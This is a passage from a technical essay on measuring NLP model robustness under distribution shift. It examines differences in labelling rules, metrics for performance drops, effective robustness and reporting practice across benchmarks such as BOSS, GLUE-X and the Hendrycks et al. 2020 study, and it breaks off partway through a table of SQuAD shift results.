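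In their study of abusive language, *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) separated differences in class definitions from differences in topics and class proportions. They trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussions, where "toxic" covers rude or hateful comments that are "likely to make a person leave a conversation". They tested it on four kinds of abuse from two Twitter datasets. In Founta and colleagues' dataset, "abusive" includes any "strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language", while "hateful" requires hatred of a person or group, or an intent to demean a group. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, a tweet counts as racist or sexist if, among other things, it "defends xenophobia or sexism", even if it is polite.

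The classifier transferred best to the abusive class, whose definition is closest to "toxic", and worst to the sexist class. Broad differences in topic don't explain this. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko sorted the texts into general topics, topics associated with abuse, and topics specific to Wikipedia:

| Class | General | Associated with abuse | Specific to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (training data) | 48% | 34% | 18% |
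| Abusive | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| Sexist | 50% | 35% | 15% |

By this division, the sexist tweets resemble the toxic training comments more than the abusive tweets do, yet they were harder to classify. But the categories are very coarse, and many sexist tweets may contain no swear words. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko note that most definitions of abuse include explicit abuse, whereas definitions of implicit abuse vary much more. Text that is harder to classify therefore also tends to be text on which definitions differ.

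Fortuna and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern across nine abuse datasets. They first merged categories that seemed equivalent, such as "sexism" and "misogyny", then trained four kinds of classifier. Models trained to recognize toxic, abusive or offensive language generally transferred better than models trained on hate speech.

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also removed the Wikipedia-specific topics, which made up 54% of the training comments. The classifier then got better at recognizing both abusive and normal tweets, and did no worse on Wikipedia. The definitions had stayed the same, so this part of the drop came from the choice of training texts. A builder who finds a mismatch in the guidelines therefore can't attribute the whole drop to it.

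BOSS contains some evidence that labelling rules don't have a large effect. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo a few labelled examples in the prompt, either from Amazon or from the training part of the test dataset. Examples from the test dataset should help if the main problem is an unfamiliar labelling rule, but they raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on DynaSent and 1.5 on SemEval, and lowered it by 0.1 on SST. With text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on DynaSent and fell by more than 3 on both SemEval and SST.

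A few examples may not be enough to teach a rule, especially if none of them is a borderline case. The gains were larger in question answering, where examples from the test dataset raised gpt-3.5-turbo's F1 score by 3.5 points on AdvQA and 6.3 on NewsQA. Yuan and colleagues suggest that differences in text length or question style explain these gains. The examples could also have shown the model how long an answer should be.

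### Differences that are absent from the text

Even identical guidelines don't ensure identical labels, because annotators interpret them differently. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, provide a way to describe this. They consider variables outside the text, such as attributes of the people who wrote or labelled it. With Z for such a variable, the probability of a label given the text is

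P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z = z) P(Z = z|X)

Suppose lenient annotators label "It passes the time" positive 90% of the time and strict annotators 20% of the time. If 80% of the source dataset's annotators are lenient and the rest are strict, the probability of a positive label is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. If 20% of the test set's annotators are lenient, it is 0.34. The usual label is then positive in the source dataset and negative in the test set, although each group judges the sentence the same way in both.

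A common way to predict performance on new texts is to give more weight to source examples that resemble them. This can't correct for differences in Z, which the model never sees. It also can't correct for details of the text that disappear when the model converts it to numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore add a margin to the predicted loss:

worst-case loss = predicted loss + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν

Here σ measures how poorly the model's representation of a text predicts its loss, and ν measures how unevenly the source examples must be weighted to resemble the target. Both can be estimated from data. C_Y measures how much the missing variables would help explain the loss, and C_D measures how much they would help explain the difference between the datasets. ρ reflects how closely these two effects are related. For example, with a predicted error rate of 20%, ρ = 1, C_Y = C_D = 0.5, σ = 0.3 and ν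 = 1.5, the worst-case error rate is 0.20 + 0.11, or about 31%.

Nobody can calculate C_Y, C_D and ρ directly without knowing which variables are missing, so Lin and colleagues propose plausible ranges based on the observed data. If a suite has labelled test sets, a researcher can instead increase these values until the worst case matches the actual loss, which indicates how strong the missing variables would have to be. This doesn't identify the variables, because the same values could result from different annotators or from information that the model failed to represent.

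The method also assumes that every combination of text and missing variable in the target could have occurred in the source. A change in the mix of lenient and strict annotators meets this condition, but an entirely new set of guidelines doesn't, because no source example was labeled under them. In that case a builder has to compare the guidelines and collect new labels.

### A checking procedure

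The first step is to compare the two datasets' labeling guidelines side by side and record, for each label, who assigned it, what they saw and how they were supposed to treat borderline cases. A star rating from the author of a review and a stranger's judgment of one sentence are different kinds of label, even if both end up as "positive". The comparison should also cover any label conversions the builder made and a few invented texts that the two sets of guidelines would treat differently.

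The next step is for at least two people to relabel a random sample of the shifted test set under the source dataset's rules, without seeing the existing labels or the model's answers. Relabelling only the model's errors would take less work, but it would miss items where the model's answer matches a label that is wrong under the source rules.

The same people should also relabel a sample from the source dataset. Yang and colleagues' human baseline resembles the first half of this check. Without the relabelled source sample, a low human score could also mean that the annotators had not fully learned the source dataset's labelling rule.

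Suppose 500 items come from each dataset. The new labels match the old ones on 470 source items (94%) and 420 shifted items (84%). The model's scores might then look like this:

| Scoring method | Source sample | Shifted sample | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 450 of 500 (90.0%) | 350 of 500 (70.0%) | 20.0 |
| Only items where old and new labels match | 441 of 470 (93.8%) | 340 of 420 (81.0%) | 12.9 |
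| New labels for all items | 459 of 500 (91.8%) | 396 of 500 (79.2%) | 12.6 |

In this example, roughly 7 of the 20 points disappear once both datasets follow the same labeling rule. The rest could reflect weak generalization, though the new texts may also be harder.

People tend to agree on easy texts, so scoring only the matching items tends to leave out harder ones. The source sample therefore needs the same filtering. The last row avoids this problem by keeping every item, but it depends entirely on the new annotators. Reporting both scores makes it easier to notice if either is misleading.

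The 84% agreement is roughly the highest score to expect from a model that follows the source rules as well as these people do. With 500 items, its margin of error is about 3 points either way. A model can still score higher, as ELECTRA-large did on the sentiment sets in GLUE-X, because it may pick up regularities in the labels that the annotators don't notice.

This procedure takes far less work than building a dataset, and it is needed only once per pair of datasets. If agreement on the shifted set is much lower than on the source set, the builder can publish the new labels, restrict the test to classes with the same meaning, or replace the test set.

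### When a different definition is part of the test

A critic could reply that users also have their own definitions. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko point out that commercial definitions of offensive language depend on community norms and keep changing. If a company sells one toxicity filter to a gaming forum and a support group for teenagers, each will judge it by its own rules, and wrong decisions will cause trouble whatever the cause of the error.

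This is a good argument when the question is whether a particular model will work for particular users, provided the test labels follow those users' rules and the company intends to use the model without adjusting it. Removing the disputed items would then make the filter look better than it is.

The argument is much weaker for a general suite. Some of the rules in BOSS arose when researchers converted labels to a common format, and a forum seems unlikely to choose them. For example, an insult that Implicit Hate's annotators marked as "not hate" becomes "benign" in BOSS, although those annotators never said it was acceptable.

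The argument also doesn't justify using such a test to compare training methods. A method can improve on the disputed items only by departing from the rule in its training data. For example, a method that makes a model flag fewer insults would score higher on Implicit Hate but lower on a forum that bans insults. The company needs a way to tell the model which rule to apply, such as a few hundred labelled examples from the new forum, or the forum's guidelines in the prompt.

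## Measuring and reporting the drop

A drop in score does not show whether the new texts are harder for every model or whether this particular model transfers badly. Researchers also report drops in different units and average them differently, which can easily lead to wrong comparisons, as a table in the GLUE-X paper shows.

### Points, percentages and ranks

The relative drop expresses the loss in points as a share of the ID score:

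relative drop = 100 × (ID − OOD) / ID

Which of two models looks more robust can depend on whether the drop is reported in points or as a percentage of the ID score. A model that falls from 90 to 72 loses 18 points, or 20% of its ID score, while one that falls from 60 to 45 loses 15 points, or 25%.

Yang and colleagues rank their 19 fine-tuned models by relative drop. T5-small comes fifth and ELECTRA-base fifteenth, although ELECTRA-base has the higher average on both the source datasets (85.92 against 80.35) and the shifted test sets (67.78 against 65.43). On these averages, ELECTRA-base is the better choice. T5-small ranks higher by drop partly because its source average is lower.

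Neither unit takes guessing into account. In BOSS, the plain fine-tuned model falls from 89.40 on MNLI to 36.19 on ANLI, and from 93.14 on SQuAD to 37.47 on SearchQA. The relative drops are almost the same, at 59.5% and 59.8%. But with three equally common labels, guessing on ANLI would give about 33%, while guessing a span of text on SearchQA would give almost nothing. If c is the score from guessing, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappears is

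(ID − OOD) / (ID − c)

For ANLI this is 53.2 / 56.1, or 95%. The model has lost nearly everything it learned when tested on ANLI, but it still finds a fair number of answers on SearchQA.

The relative drop across several tasks depends on the order of calculation. Yang and colleagues first average the scores and then calculate one relative drop, which gives 16.3% for ELECTRA-large. Calculating the relative drop for each task and averaging the eight results gives 17.1%, because CoLA, where the model loses almost half of its score, then counts for more. Either method is acceptable, but readers need to know which one produced the number.

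GLUE-X also reports an average rank, which it calls the Friedman rank. For each of n tasks, the models are put in order of their scores, and

average rank = (1/n) Σ rankᵢ

On the shifted test sets, ELECTRA-large comes first on four tasks, second on one, third on two and fifth on one, so its average rank is 17/8 = 2.13. Averaging ranks keeps one extreme task from dominating, but it also gives ELECTRA-large's 11.6-point lead on CoLA no more weight than its 0.8-point lead on sentiment. On QNLI, ELECTRA-large ranks below BART-large by only 0.01 points. The rank also depends on which other models are included. Without T5-small and T5-base, ELECTRA-large would move from fifth to third on MRPC with the same score.

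### GPT-3.5 and ELECTRA-large in one unit

Yang and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 ("GPT-3") and gpt-3.5-turbo ("GPT-3.5"), on 1,000 items per task. Each prompt included one labelled example per class from the source dataset. The table compares the figures in the average-drop column with drops recalculated from the ID and OOD averages.

| | ID | OOD | Drop as published | Drop in points | Relative drop |
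|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 87.10 | 80.14 | 7.82 | 6.96 | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 | 76.49 | 64.98 | 11.51 | 11.51 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.39 | 66.90 | 11.49 | 11.49 | 14.7% |
| ELECTRA-large | 89.18 | 74.62 | 21.87 | 14.56 | 16.3% |

The published column mixes units. The figures for the OpenAI models are in points, and those for humans and ELECTRA-large are percentages of the ID score.

The 21.87 for ELECTRA-large contains another mistake. It follows from an OOD average of 69.68, but the eight scores in that row average 74.68, exactly five points more. (The 74.62 above comes from the main results, which have a slightly lower sentiment score.) Elsewhere, the paper gives the correct relative drop of 16.33%.

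In the published table, ELECTRA-large appears to lose nearly twice as much as GPT-3.5, and Yang and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's OOD score as only slightly lower. With the errors corrected, the relative drops are close and ELECTRA-large is 7.7 points ahead on the shifted test sets. Much of the remaining difference in the drops comes from CoLA. Without it, ELECTRA-large loses 12.5% and GPT-3.5 loses 11.8%, a difference too small to show which is more robust. GPT-3.5's relative drop is about one and a half times the human drop in the published figures, and nearly twice the human drop after correction.

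### Harder data or poor transfer

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that the usual drop has the wrong reference point, or at least an incomplete one. They add a second model, trained on data from the same source as the shifted test set, and use three scores:

- SS: trained and tested on the source dataset (the ID score)
- ST: trained on the source dataset and tested on the target dataset (the OOD score)
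- TT: trained and tested on the target dataset

From these they calculate

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

in-domain difference = SS − TT

The source drop is the ordinary drop in points. It equals the target drop plus the in-domain difference, so it combines the loss from training on other data with how much harder the target dataset is than the source dataset.

Suppose a sentiment model trained on product reviews scores 92 on held-out reviews and 71 on tweets, a source drop of 21 points. The same kind of model trained on an equal number of tweets scores 72 on held-out tweets. The target drop is therefore only 1 point, and the in-domain difference is 20. Most of the source drop reflects the difficulty of tweets rather than a serious failure to generalize. Tweets are hard even for a model trained on them, perhaps because they are short and full of irony.

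Calderon and colleagues illustrate the possible combinations with three datasets, A, B and C. A model trained and tested on the same dataset scores 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C.

| Training and test data | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| From A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
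| From C to A | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 | Unobserved |
| From C to B | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |

The source drop is the same in the first two rows, but on C the model beats one trained on C. In the third row the score rises by 15 points, so the source drop doesn't show that training on A would have added another 5. The IMDb result in BOSS could be a similar case. The model trained on Amazon reviews scored 1.75 points higher on IMDb than on Amazon, but without the score of a model trained on IMDb, nobody can tell whether it transferred well or IMDb is just easy.

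To measure target drops, Calderon and colleagues needed to use each dataset for both training and testing. They built a benchmark of seven tasks, including summarization and question generation. Each task has five or six domains, with training sets of equal size. For example, the NLI domains are five genres from MNLI, and the question-answering domains are SQuAD topics such as history and technology. Across 21 models and various training set-ups, the benchmark produced more than 14,000 shifts.

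In every task, the source drop varied more across pairs of domains than the target drop did. For fine-tuned NLI models, the standard deviation was 3.06 points for the source drop and 1.29 for the target drop. The in-domain difference accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop but only 6% of the variation in the target drop. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model judges opinions about particular features of a product, the in-domain difference accounted for only 27% of the variation in the source drop. Drops in that task were large by either measure, averaging 23.9 points for RoBERTa-large, so the shift itself was a problem.

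The source drop includes the in-domain difference by definition, so the two must be closely related whenever the target drop is small and steady. This partly explains the percentages, but the finding is still useful because the definition does not require the target drop to be small.

If a researcher tests every pair of domains in both directions, each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so the average source drop equals the average target drop. GLUE-X and BOSS don't have this balance because each task has only one source dataset. BOSS also chose test sets on which the model scored poorly. If some of those sets are hard for any model, the average source drop in BOSS will be larger than the average target drop. Neither suite reports scores for models trained on the target data, so the size of the difference is unknown.

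Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, and prefer the target drop if only one is available. This preference needs two qualifications.

The target drop includes any difference in labelling rules between the source and target datasets. A model trained on the target data learns the target's rule, while a model trained on the source loses points wherever the two rules differ. The model trained on the target data can also use shortcuts that exist only in that data. A target drop is therefore evidence of poor transfer only if the labels mean the same thing in both datasets.

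The two training sets should also be equally large. In BOSS, the source dataset for named entity recognition has 131,768 training examples and WNUT has 3,395. A model trained on WNUT could do badly because its training set is so small, which would make the target drop too small or even negative. A builder could train both models on 3,395 examples for this comparison. E-NER and AdvCivil have no training part, so the builder would have to set aside some of their examples for training.

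Splitting the loss in this way may also help explain why the similarity scores in BOSS predicted difficulty so poorly. Calderon and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the word frequencies of two domains differ. For fine-tuned sentiment models, its rank correlation was 0.73 with the target drop and 0.43 with the source drop. Textual distance doesn't measure how hard a dataset is for all models, so it should correlate more strongly with the target drop, which removes this effect. However, distance predicted even the target drop poorly in NLI and question answering, where the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.02.

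### What the ID score predicts

Whether a good ID score predicts a good OOD score depends on whether the comparison is across models or across datasets. Users comparing two models on a fixed pair of datasets want to know whether the model that does better on the source will also do better on the target, while users who have already chosen a model want to know which datasets it will do well on.

When one model is tested on many pairs of domains, its ID score is a poor predictor of its OOD score. For fine-tuned NLI models, Calderon and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.28 between SS and ST, against 0.82 between TT and ST. The difficulty of the target dataset matters far more than the model's performance on the source dataset. This is a practical reason to label some target data before deployment, even if it is never used for training.

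When many models are tested on the same pair of datasets, their in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are often strongly correlated. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which Yuan and colleagues cite as background for their analysis, reported such a correlation in image classification. According to Yang and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) also found a linear relationship in a study of 172 image datasets and 31,000 networks, but it depended largely on the dataset.

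If the relationship is linear, it provides a fairer standard than the drop. A researcher fits a line to the scores of ordinary models and asks whether a new model lies above it:

effective robustness = OOD − (a + b × ID)

Here a and b are the intercept and slope of the line. A model with an effective robustness of 3 scores 3 points higher on the shifted test set than expected from its ID score.

A least-squares line fitted to the average OOD and ID scores of the 19 fine-tuned models in GLUE-X, with OOD as the outcome, has a slope of 1.20 and an intercept of −33.2. The correlation is 0.96. Because the slope is greater than 1, models with higher ID scores have smaller drops even when their OOD scores are no better than the line predicts. The predicted drop is 17.6 points at an ID score of 80 and 15.6 points at 90.

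| | ID | OOD | Drop in points | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.6 | +1.2 |
| ELECTRA-base | 85.92 | 67.78 | 18.1 | −1.7 |
| T5-small | 80.35 | 65.43 | 14.9 | +2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.39 | 66.90 | 11.5 | +6.4 |

ELECTRA-large's drop is 2.2 points smaller than the average for the 19 models, and its high ID score accounts for almost half of that difference. T5-small has the highest effective robustness of the fine-tuned models and ELECTRA-base has the lowest, although ELECTRA-base still scores higher than T5-small on the shifted test sets.

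GPT-3.5 lies far above the line. This could be a real advantage of prompting, since a model that sees one example per class has little chance to learn the quirks of the source dataset. But the same lack of training lowers its ID score, which raises effective robustness without improving its answers on the new texts. Its ID score is also slightly below the range of the models used to fit the line, and the test sets may have been in its pretraining data. Effective robustness is most informative when it compares models that learned in similar ways.

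The relationship is weaker on some GLUE-X tasks. Yang and colleagues write in the main text that ID and OOD performance are inversely correlated on MRPC, but in an appendix they call the linear correlation on MRPC and QQP extremely weak. Neither description fits their published scores very well. Across the 19 models, the correlation is 0.60 on MRPC and 0.71 on QQP, compared with 0.95 on STS-B.

The ID score is nonetheless a poor guide to the OOD score on the two paraphrase tasks. On QQP, the models all score within 2 points of one another on the source dataset, but their scores on the shifted test sets differ by up to 12.5 points. On MRPC, T5-small's ID score is 2 points lower than ELECTRA-base's, but its OOD score is 12 points higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that an inverse relation can appear when the test sample is small. This can't be the reason on MRPC, because its shifted test sets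 have more than 420,000 examples in total.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) report inverse relations elsewhere in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, which Yang and colleagues cite. A builder therefore can't assume that OOD scores rise with ID scores on a new pair of datasets, and has to plot the scores of several models to check.

### The three patterns in BOSS

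Yuan and colleagues studied the relationship in more detail by producing models with a wide range of ID scores. They varied four things:

- Model size: the small, base and large versions of T5 and DeBERTa.
- Training steps: they tested each model before training, at every tenth of the first pass through the data, and after each full pass.
- Training data: they sampled different numbers of examples, with five repetitions for each number.
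- Trainable weights: instead of all the weights, they trained small added components called adapters. For question answering, even very few adapter weights gave a high ID score, so they trained a soft prompt instead, a short series of numbers placed before the text.

They then plotted the OOD score against the ID score and fitted lines to the points. On most pairs for sentiment, toxicity and named entity recognition, the OOD score rises in a straight line with the ID score. In named entity recognition, the line for CoNLL is closest to equal scores on both datasets and the line for WNUT is furthest from it. For two of the toxicity sets, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, weak models do better on the shifted test set than on the source, and the order reverses as the ID score rises. (On the third, AdvCivil, the OOD score falls as the ID score rises.)

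In question answering, the OOD score rises slowly with the ID score at first, then much faster beyond a certain ID score. This bend is sharpest for SearchQA and mildest for NewsQA. In NLI, the OOD score first falls and then recovers as the ID score rises, so the points form a V.

The boundaries between the three patterns are not entirely clear. The sentiment plots contain a flatter line that starts at an ID accuracy of about 60% and mainly fits T5-small, and a steeper one that starts at about 85% and fits the base and large versions. Yuan and colleagues classify this as the straight-line pattern because both lines rise, but someone who saw only the points could just as well call it a line with a bend.

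They also checked the points by hand and removed outliers "to make the fitting results clearer", without giving a rule for identifying them. Removing even one point can change the result a lot. If four models have ID scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 and OOD scores of 40, 45, 50 and 55, the correlation is 1. Adding a fifth model with an ID score of 85 and an OOD score of 35 lowers it to 0.39. That model may have had a faulty training run, or it may be evidence that the ID score is unreliable. The published fits show the general shape of the relationship, but they probably overstate how precisely one score predicts the other.

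### Whether shortcuts explain the bend and the V

Yuan and colleagues explain the bend with earlier work suggesting that models first learn shortcuts and only later learn the task more fully. The shortcuts raise the ID score but do little for the OOD score. To explain the V, they cite a finding that medium-sized models do worse than small ones on some tests because they are good enough to learn a distracting task but not to ignore it. In NLI, the distracting task could be checking how many words the premise and the hypothesis share.

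This explanation is plausible, especially for ANLI, because people wrote its examples to fool models. But Yuan and colleagues did not measure shortcut use at any stage of training, and their figures also allow simpler explanations.

A bend can result from the scale alone. Scores can't exceed 100%, so equal improvements in ability produce unequal gains in accuracy. Suppose that moving to a new dataset always lowers the log odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 2. Models with ID accuracies of 50%, 70%, 90% and 95% then have OOD accuracies of 12%, 24%, 55% and 72%. Going from 50% to 70% ID adds 12 points of OOD accuracy, while going from 90% to 95% adds 17. On a plot of raw scores this looks like a turning point, although the shift lowers the log odds by the same amount for every model. Plotting the log odds would show whether the bend in question answering has this cause.

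Combining models of different sizes in one plot can also produce a bend, as the sentiment plots suggest. Showing that the bend reflects two stages of learning would require finding it in the scores of a single model during training.

For ContractNLI, the left side of the V may come from models that have barely learned to answer. Yuan and colleagues also tested T0-3B and the 3-billion-parameter version of T5 without fine-tuning, and both scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI. Two different models are unlikely to match so precisely unless both gave the same label to nearly every item. T5-base, after fine-tuning on MNLI, scored 37.06%. Even without learning a shortcut, a model could start at about 46% by repeating a common label, lose points when it begins to use all three labels, and recover as it learns to use them properly. This explanation works less well for ANLI, where the same 3-billion-parameter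 T5 scored 33.53% without fine-tuning, about what repeating any one label would score if the three labels are equally common.

A direct test would divide the shifted test set by whether the suspected shortcut gives the right answer. In an invented set of 1,000 NLI pairs, word overlap points to the correct label in 300 and to a wrong one in 700:

| Stage of training | Correct where overlap helps | Correct where overlap misleads | Total accuracy |
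|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 of 300 | 233 of 700 | 33% |
| Middle | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 25% |
| End | 210 of 300 | 280 of 700 | 49% |

If shortcuts cause the V, accuracy should rise on the helpful pairs and fall on the misleading ones, as in the middle row. If the model has just stopped repeating a common label, accuracy should fall mainly on items with that label, whether overlap helps or not. Both tests need only the saved models and the existing test items.

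### Training runs and checkpoints

Two training runs with the same settings can give different models, because the starting values of some weights and the order of the examples are random. The ID scores may be nearly identical while the OOD scores differ, since training on the source dataset doesn't determine how the model treats unfamiliar texts.

BOSS contains a possible example. Yuan and colleagues publish two sets of scores for what they describe as the same plain fine-tuned toxicity model:

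| | Civil Comments (ID) | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with robustness methods | 87.15 | 57.47 | 63.77 | 68.83 | 23.8 |
| Comparison with large language models | 88.63 | 50.67 | 62.29 | 65.74 | 29.1 |

They give no reason for the difference, which could come from separate training runs or a change in the set-up. The ID score differs by 1.5 points and the average drop by more than 5 points, which is larger than many reported gains from robustness methods.

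Repeating the training shows how much a score varies by chance. Suppose five runs give OOD scores of 70, 71, 73, 74 and 77. The mean is 73 and the standard deviation is 2.7, so the 95% margin of error for the mean is about 3.4 points either way. A score of 75 from a single run of a rival method is not enough to show that the method is better. This margin covers only the variation between training runs. A small test set adds uncertainty that repeating the training doesn't reduce, about 3.4 points either way for AdvCivil's 823 items.

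Researchers also have to decide which version of a model to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and choosing among them by OOD score would leak the test set into model selection. Yang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best ID performance, and Calderon and colleagues chose their settings on the validation part of the source data.

This rule keeps the test fair, but it doesn't find the most robust checkpoint. Where the line bends upwards, as in question answering, two checkpoints with almost the same ID score can be several points apart on the shifted test set, and the rule picks between them almost at random. Where the relationship is inverse, it tends to pick the less robust one. A researcher could also report the best OOD score among all checkpoints, labelled as one that no user could have obtained without target data. The gap between that score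 and the selected checkpoint's OOD score would show how much a better selection method could gain.

The ID score needs a separate test set too. Yang and colleagues report ID scores on GLUE's validation data and seem to have used the same data to choose the checkpoints. The best of several scores on a small set is usually a little higher than the model's true accuracy. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 85% and their errors on 300 validation items are independent, the best will score about 88%, which makes the drop look 3 points larger than it is. In practice, models trained on the same data make similar errors, so the effect is smaller, and on large validation sets it hardly matters.

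### A minimum report

Someone who wants to check or reuse a result needs the following for every pair of datasets:

- The ID and OOD scores themselves, with the metric and the number of test items. Readers can calculate any kind of drop from these, but they can't recover the scores from a drop.
- The drop in points, with the relative drop as an optional addition in its own column.
- The score that a model would get by always giving the most common label.
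- The mean and standard deviation over at least five training runs.
- The data used to choose settings and checkpoints, and confirmation that the ID score comes from other data.
- The score of a model trained on an equal amount of target data, wherever such data exist. If there are none, a human score on the same items gives at least a rough idea of their difficulty.

A report that compares several models should also plot OOD scores against ID scores for every run. If the researcher leaves any points out of the fitted line, the plot should still show those points in a different colour, along with the rule for excluding them.

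Training a model five times on each source dataset and once on each target dataset takes a lot of compute for a suite as large as BOSS. The target models' scores are the most worth sharing, because the builder can train a standard model once on each target dataset and publish the scores with the datasets. Later users who test the same model with the same amount of data could then subtract their scores from the published ones instead of training target models themselves.

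## Judging earlier results: did ad hoc splits overstate or understate robustness?

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier dataset pairs made language models look too robust, for two reasons. In some pairs, they say, the texts are so similar that the OOD score is little more than a second ID score. In others, the texts differ but the model loses almost no performance. They attribute both problems to ad hoc splits, meaning pairs that researchers chose because the datasets were familiar or convenient, without stating a selection rule.

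A small drop can be a valid result for the shift that was tested. If a sentiment model loses 2 points when it moves from reviews of Italian restaurants to reviews of Chinese ones, a restaurant website can reasonably expect a loss of about that size. The figure overstates robustness only if someone uses it to predict the loss on very different text, such as tweets. Whether the earlier studies overstated robustness therefore depends on what they tested and what people concluded from them.

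### What the earlier studies tested on

The BOSS survey lists the datasets in 25 earlier works. The table sorts them by task and counts a work once for each task it covers.

| Task | Works | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| NLI | 12 | 8 use HANS or ANLI |
| Sentiment | 9 | 7 combine SST with IMDb or with edited IMDb reviews |
| Question answering | 7 | All use SQuAD, and 3 add both NewsQA and SearchQA |
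| Toxicity | 2 | One goes from Wikipedia comments to tweets, the other uses a single dataset |
| NER | 2 | One goes from CoNLL to CrossNER, the other from OntoNotes to five datasets |

The charge fits sentiment best, because SST and IMDb are among the most similar pairs by the BOSS similarity score.

It fits NLI poorly. HANS and ANLI are hard by design, and the fine-tuned model in BOSS loses 53 points on ANLI.

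Question answering is in between. One group trained on SQuAD and tested on NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Yuan and colleagues' published scores for their own model on these five sets average 62.6, a drop of 30.5 points. This is smaller than the 42.3-point drop in BOSS, but still too large to call the model robust.

The survey contains no results, so it can't show that the earlier studies found small drops. The 2020 benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues, one of the broadest of those studies, includes enough figures to check whether its drops were small.

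### The 2020 benchmark

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted realistic shifts because they thought adversarial examples often had little to do with real-world performance. They paired SST-2, which has short reviews by critics, with IMDb, which has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. They split the other five datasets by metadata: Yelp reviews by restaurant type, Amazon reviews by product category, MNLI by genre, the sentence-similarity dataset STS-B by source, and the reading-comprehension dataset ReCoRD by news outlet.

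They tested 13 models, from a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, to RoBERTa. The table shows some results for two pretrained models. STS-B scores are correlations times 100, ReCoRD scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers, and the rest are accuracies.

| Shift | BERT-base, ID → OOD | RoBERTa-large, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to IMDb | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb to SST-2 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
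| Yelp, Italian to Chinese restaurants | 91.6 → 89.6 | 94.2 → 92.4 |
| MNLI, telephone calls to letters | 81.4 → 82.3 | 89.6 → 90.0 |
| STS-B, image captions to video captions | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| STS-B, headlines to news paraphrases | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| ReCoRD, CNN to Daily Mail | 53.2 → 46.7 | 71.5 → 72.2 |
| ReCoRD, Daily Mail to CNN | 48.2 → 51.8 | 73.0 → 73.0 |

On Amazon reviews, BERT-base did well across related categories such as men's and women's clothing, but did poorly when trained on baby clothes and tested on music. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that shift as closer to domain adaptation, although the model was given no music reviews for adaptation.

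They concluded that pretrained models lose much less performance under distribution shift than older models, and that varied pretraining data helps. Larger versions of the same model did not hold up better than smaller ones, but DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, could lose more. They also tested whether a sentiment model becomes less confident on texts from other datasets, such as newsgroup posts. When the threshold was set to flag 95% of those texts, BERT-large wrongly flagged 30.5% of ordinary film reviews on average, compared with 92.2% for one LSTM.

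The comparison between old and new models still holds up well. One LSTM lost 26.3 points when moved from IMDb to SST-2, while BERT-base lost only 4.3, so this pair of datasets separated the models of 2020 even though it looks too easy now.

The conclusion that pretrained models are "moderately robust" is easier to challenge, because it depends on how severe the shifts were. When the type of restaurant changed in the Yelp data, even the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, lost at most 7.6 points and sometimes gained. A shift that such a simple model can handle reveals little about the limits of BERT.

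Some of the larger drops, however, make the models look worse than they are. On ReCoRD, BERT-base loses 6.5 points going from CNN to Daily Mail and gains 3.6 in the other direction. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the Daily Mail questions are harder. We can calculate the target drop from their figures by subtracting the model's score from that of a model trained on the target data. It is 1.5 points on Daily Mail (48.2 − 46.7) and 1.4 on CNN (53.2 − 51.8), so the model transfers about equally well in both directions.

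The same calculation for BERT-base on STS-B's news paraphrases reduces the drop from 17.1 points to 8.9, because even a model trained on those paraphrases scores only 78.8. If the two training sets are about equally large, roughly half of the biggest BERT-base drop in the table comes from the data being difficult rather than from poor transfer.

### Changing only the source of the text

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran a much better controlled test in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They repeated the procedure that had produced SQuAD, with the same instructions, interface and requirements for crowdworkers, but took the passages from four sources: other Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They also matched the passage lengths to SQuAD's.

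They then tested over 100 models that other researchers had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. For a human baseline, they practised on 500 SQuAD questions, compared their answers with the official ones, and then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set. The table gives the drop in F1 points from the original SQuAD score.

| | New Wikipedia | New York Times | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
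| Humans | 2.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
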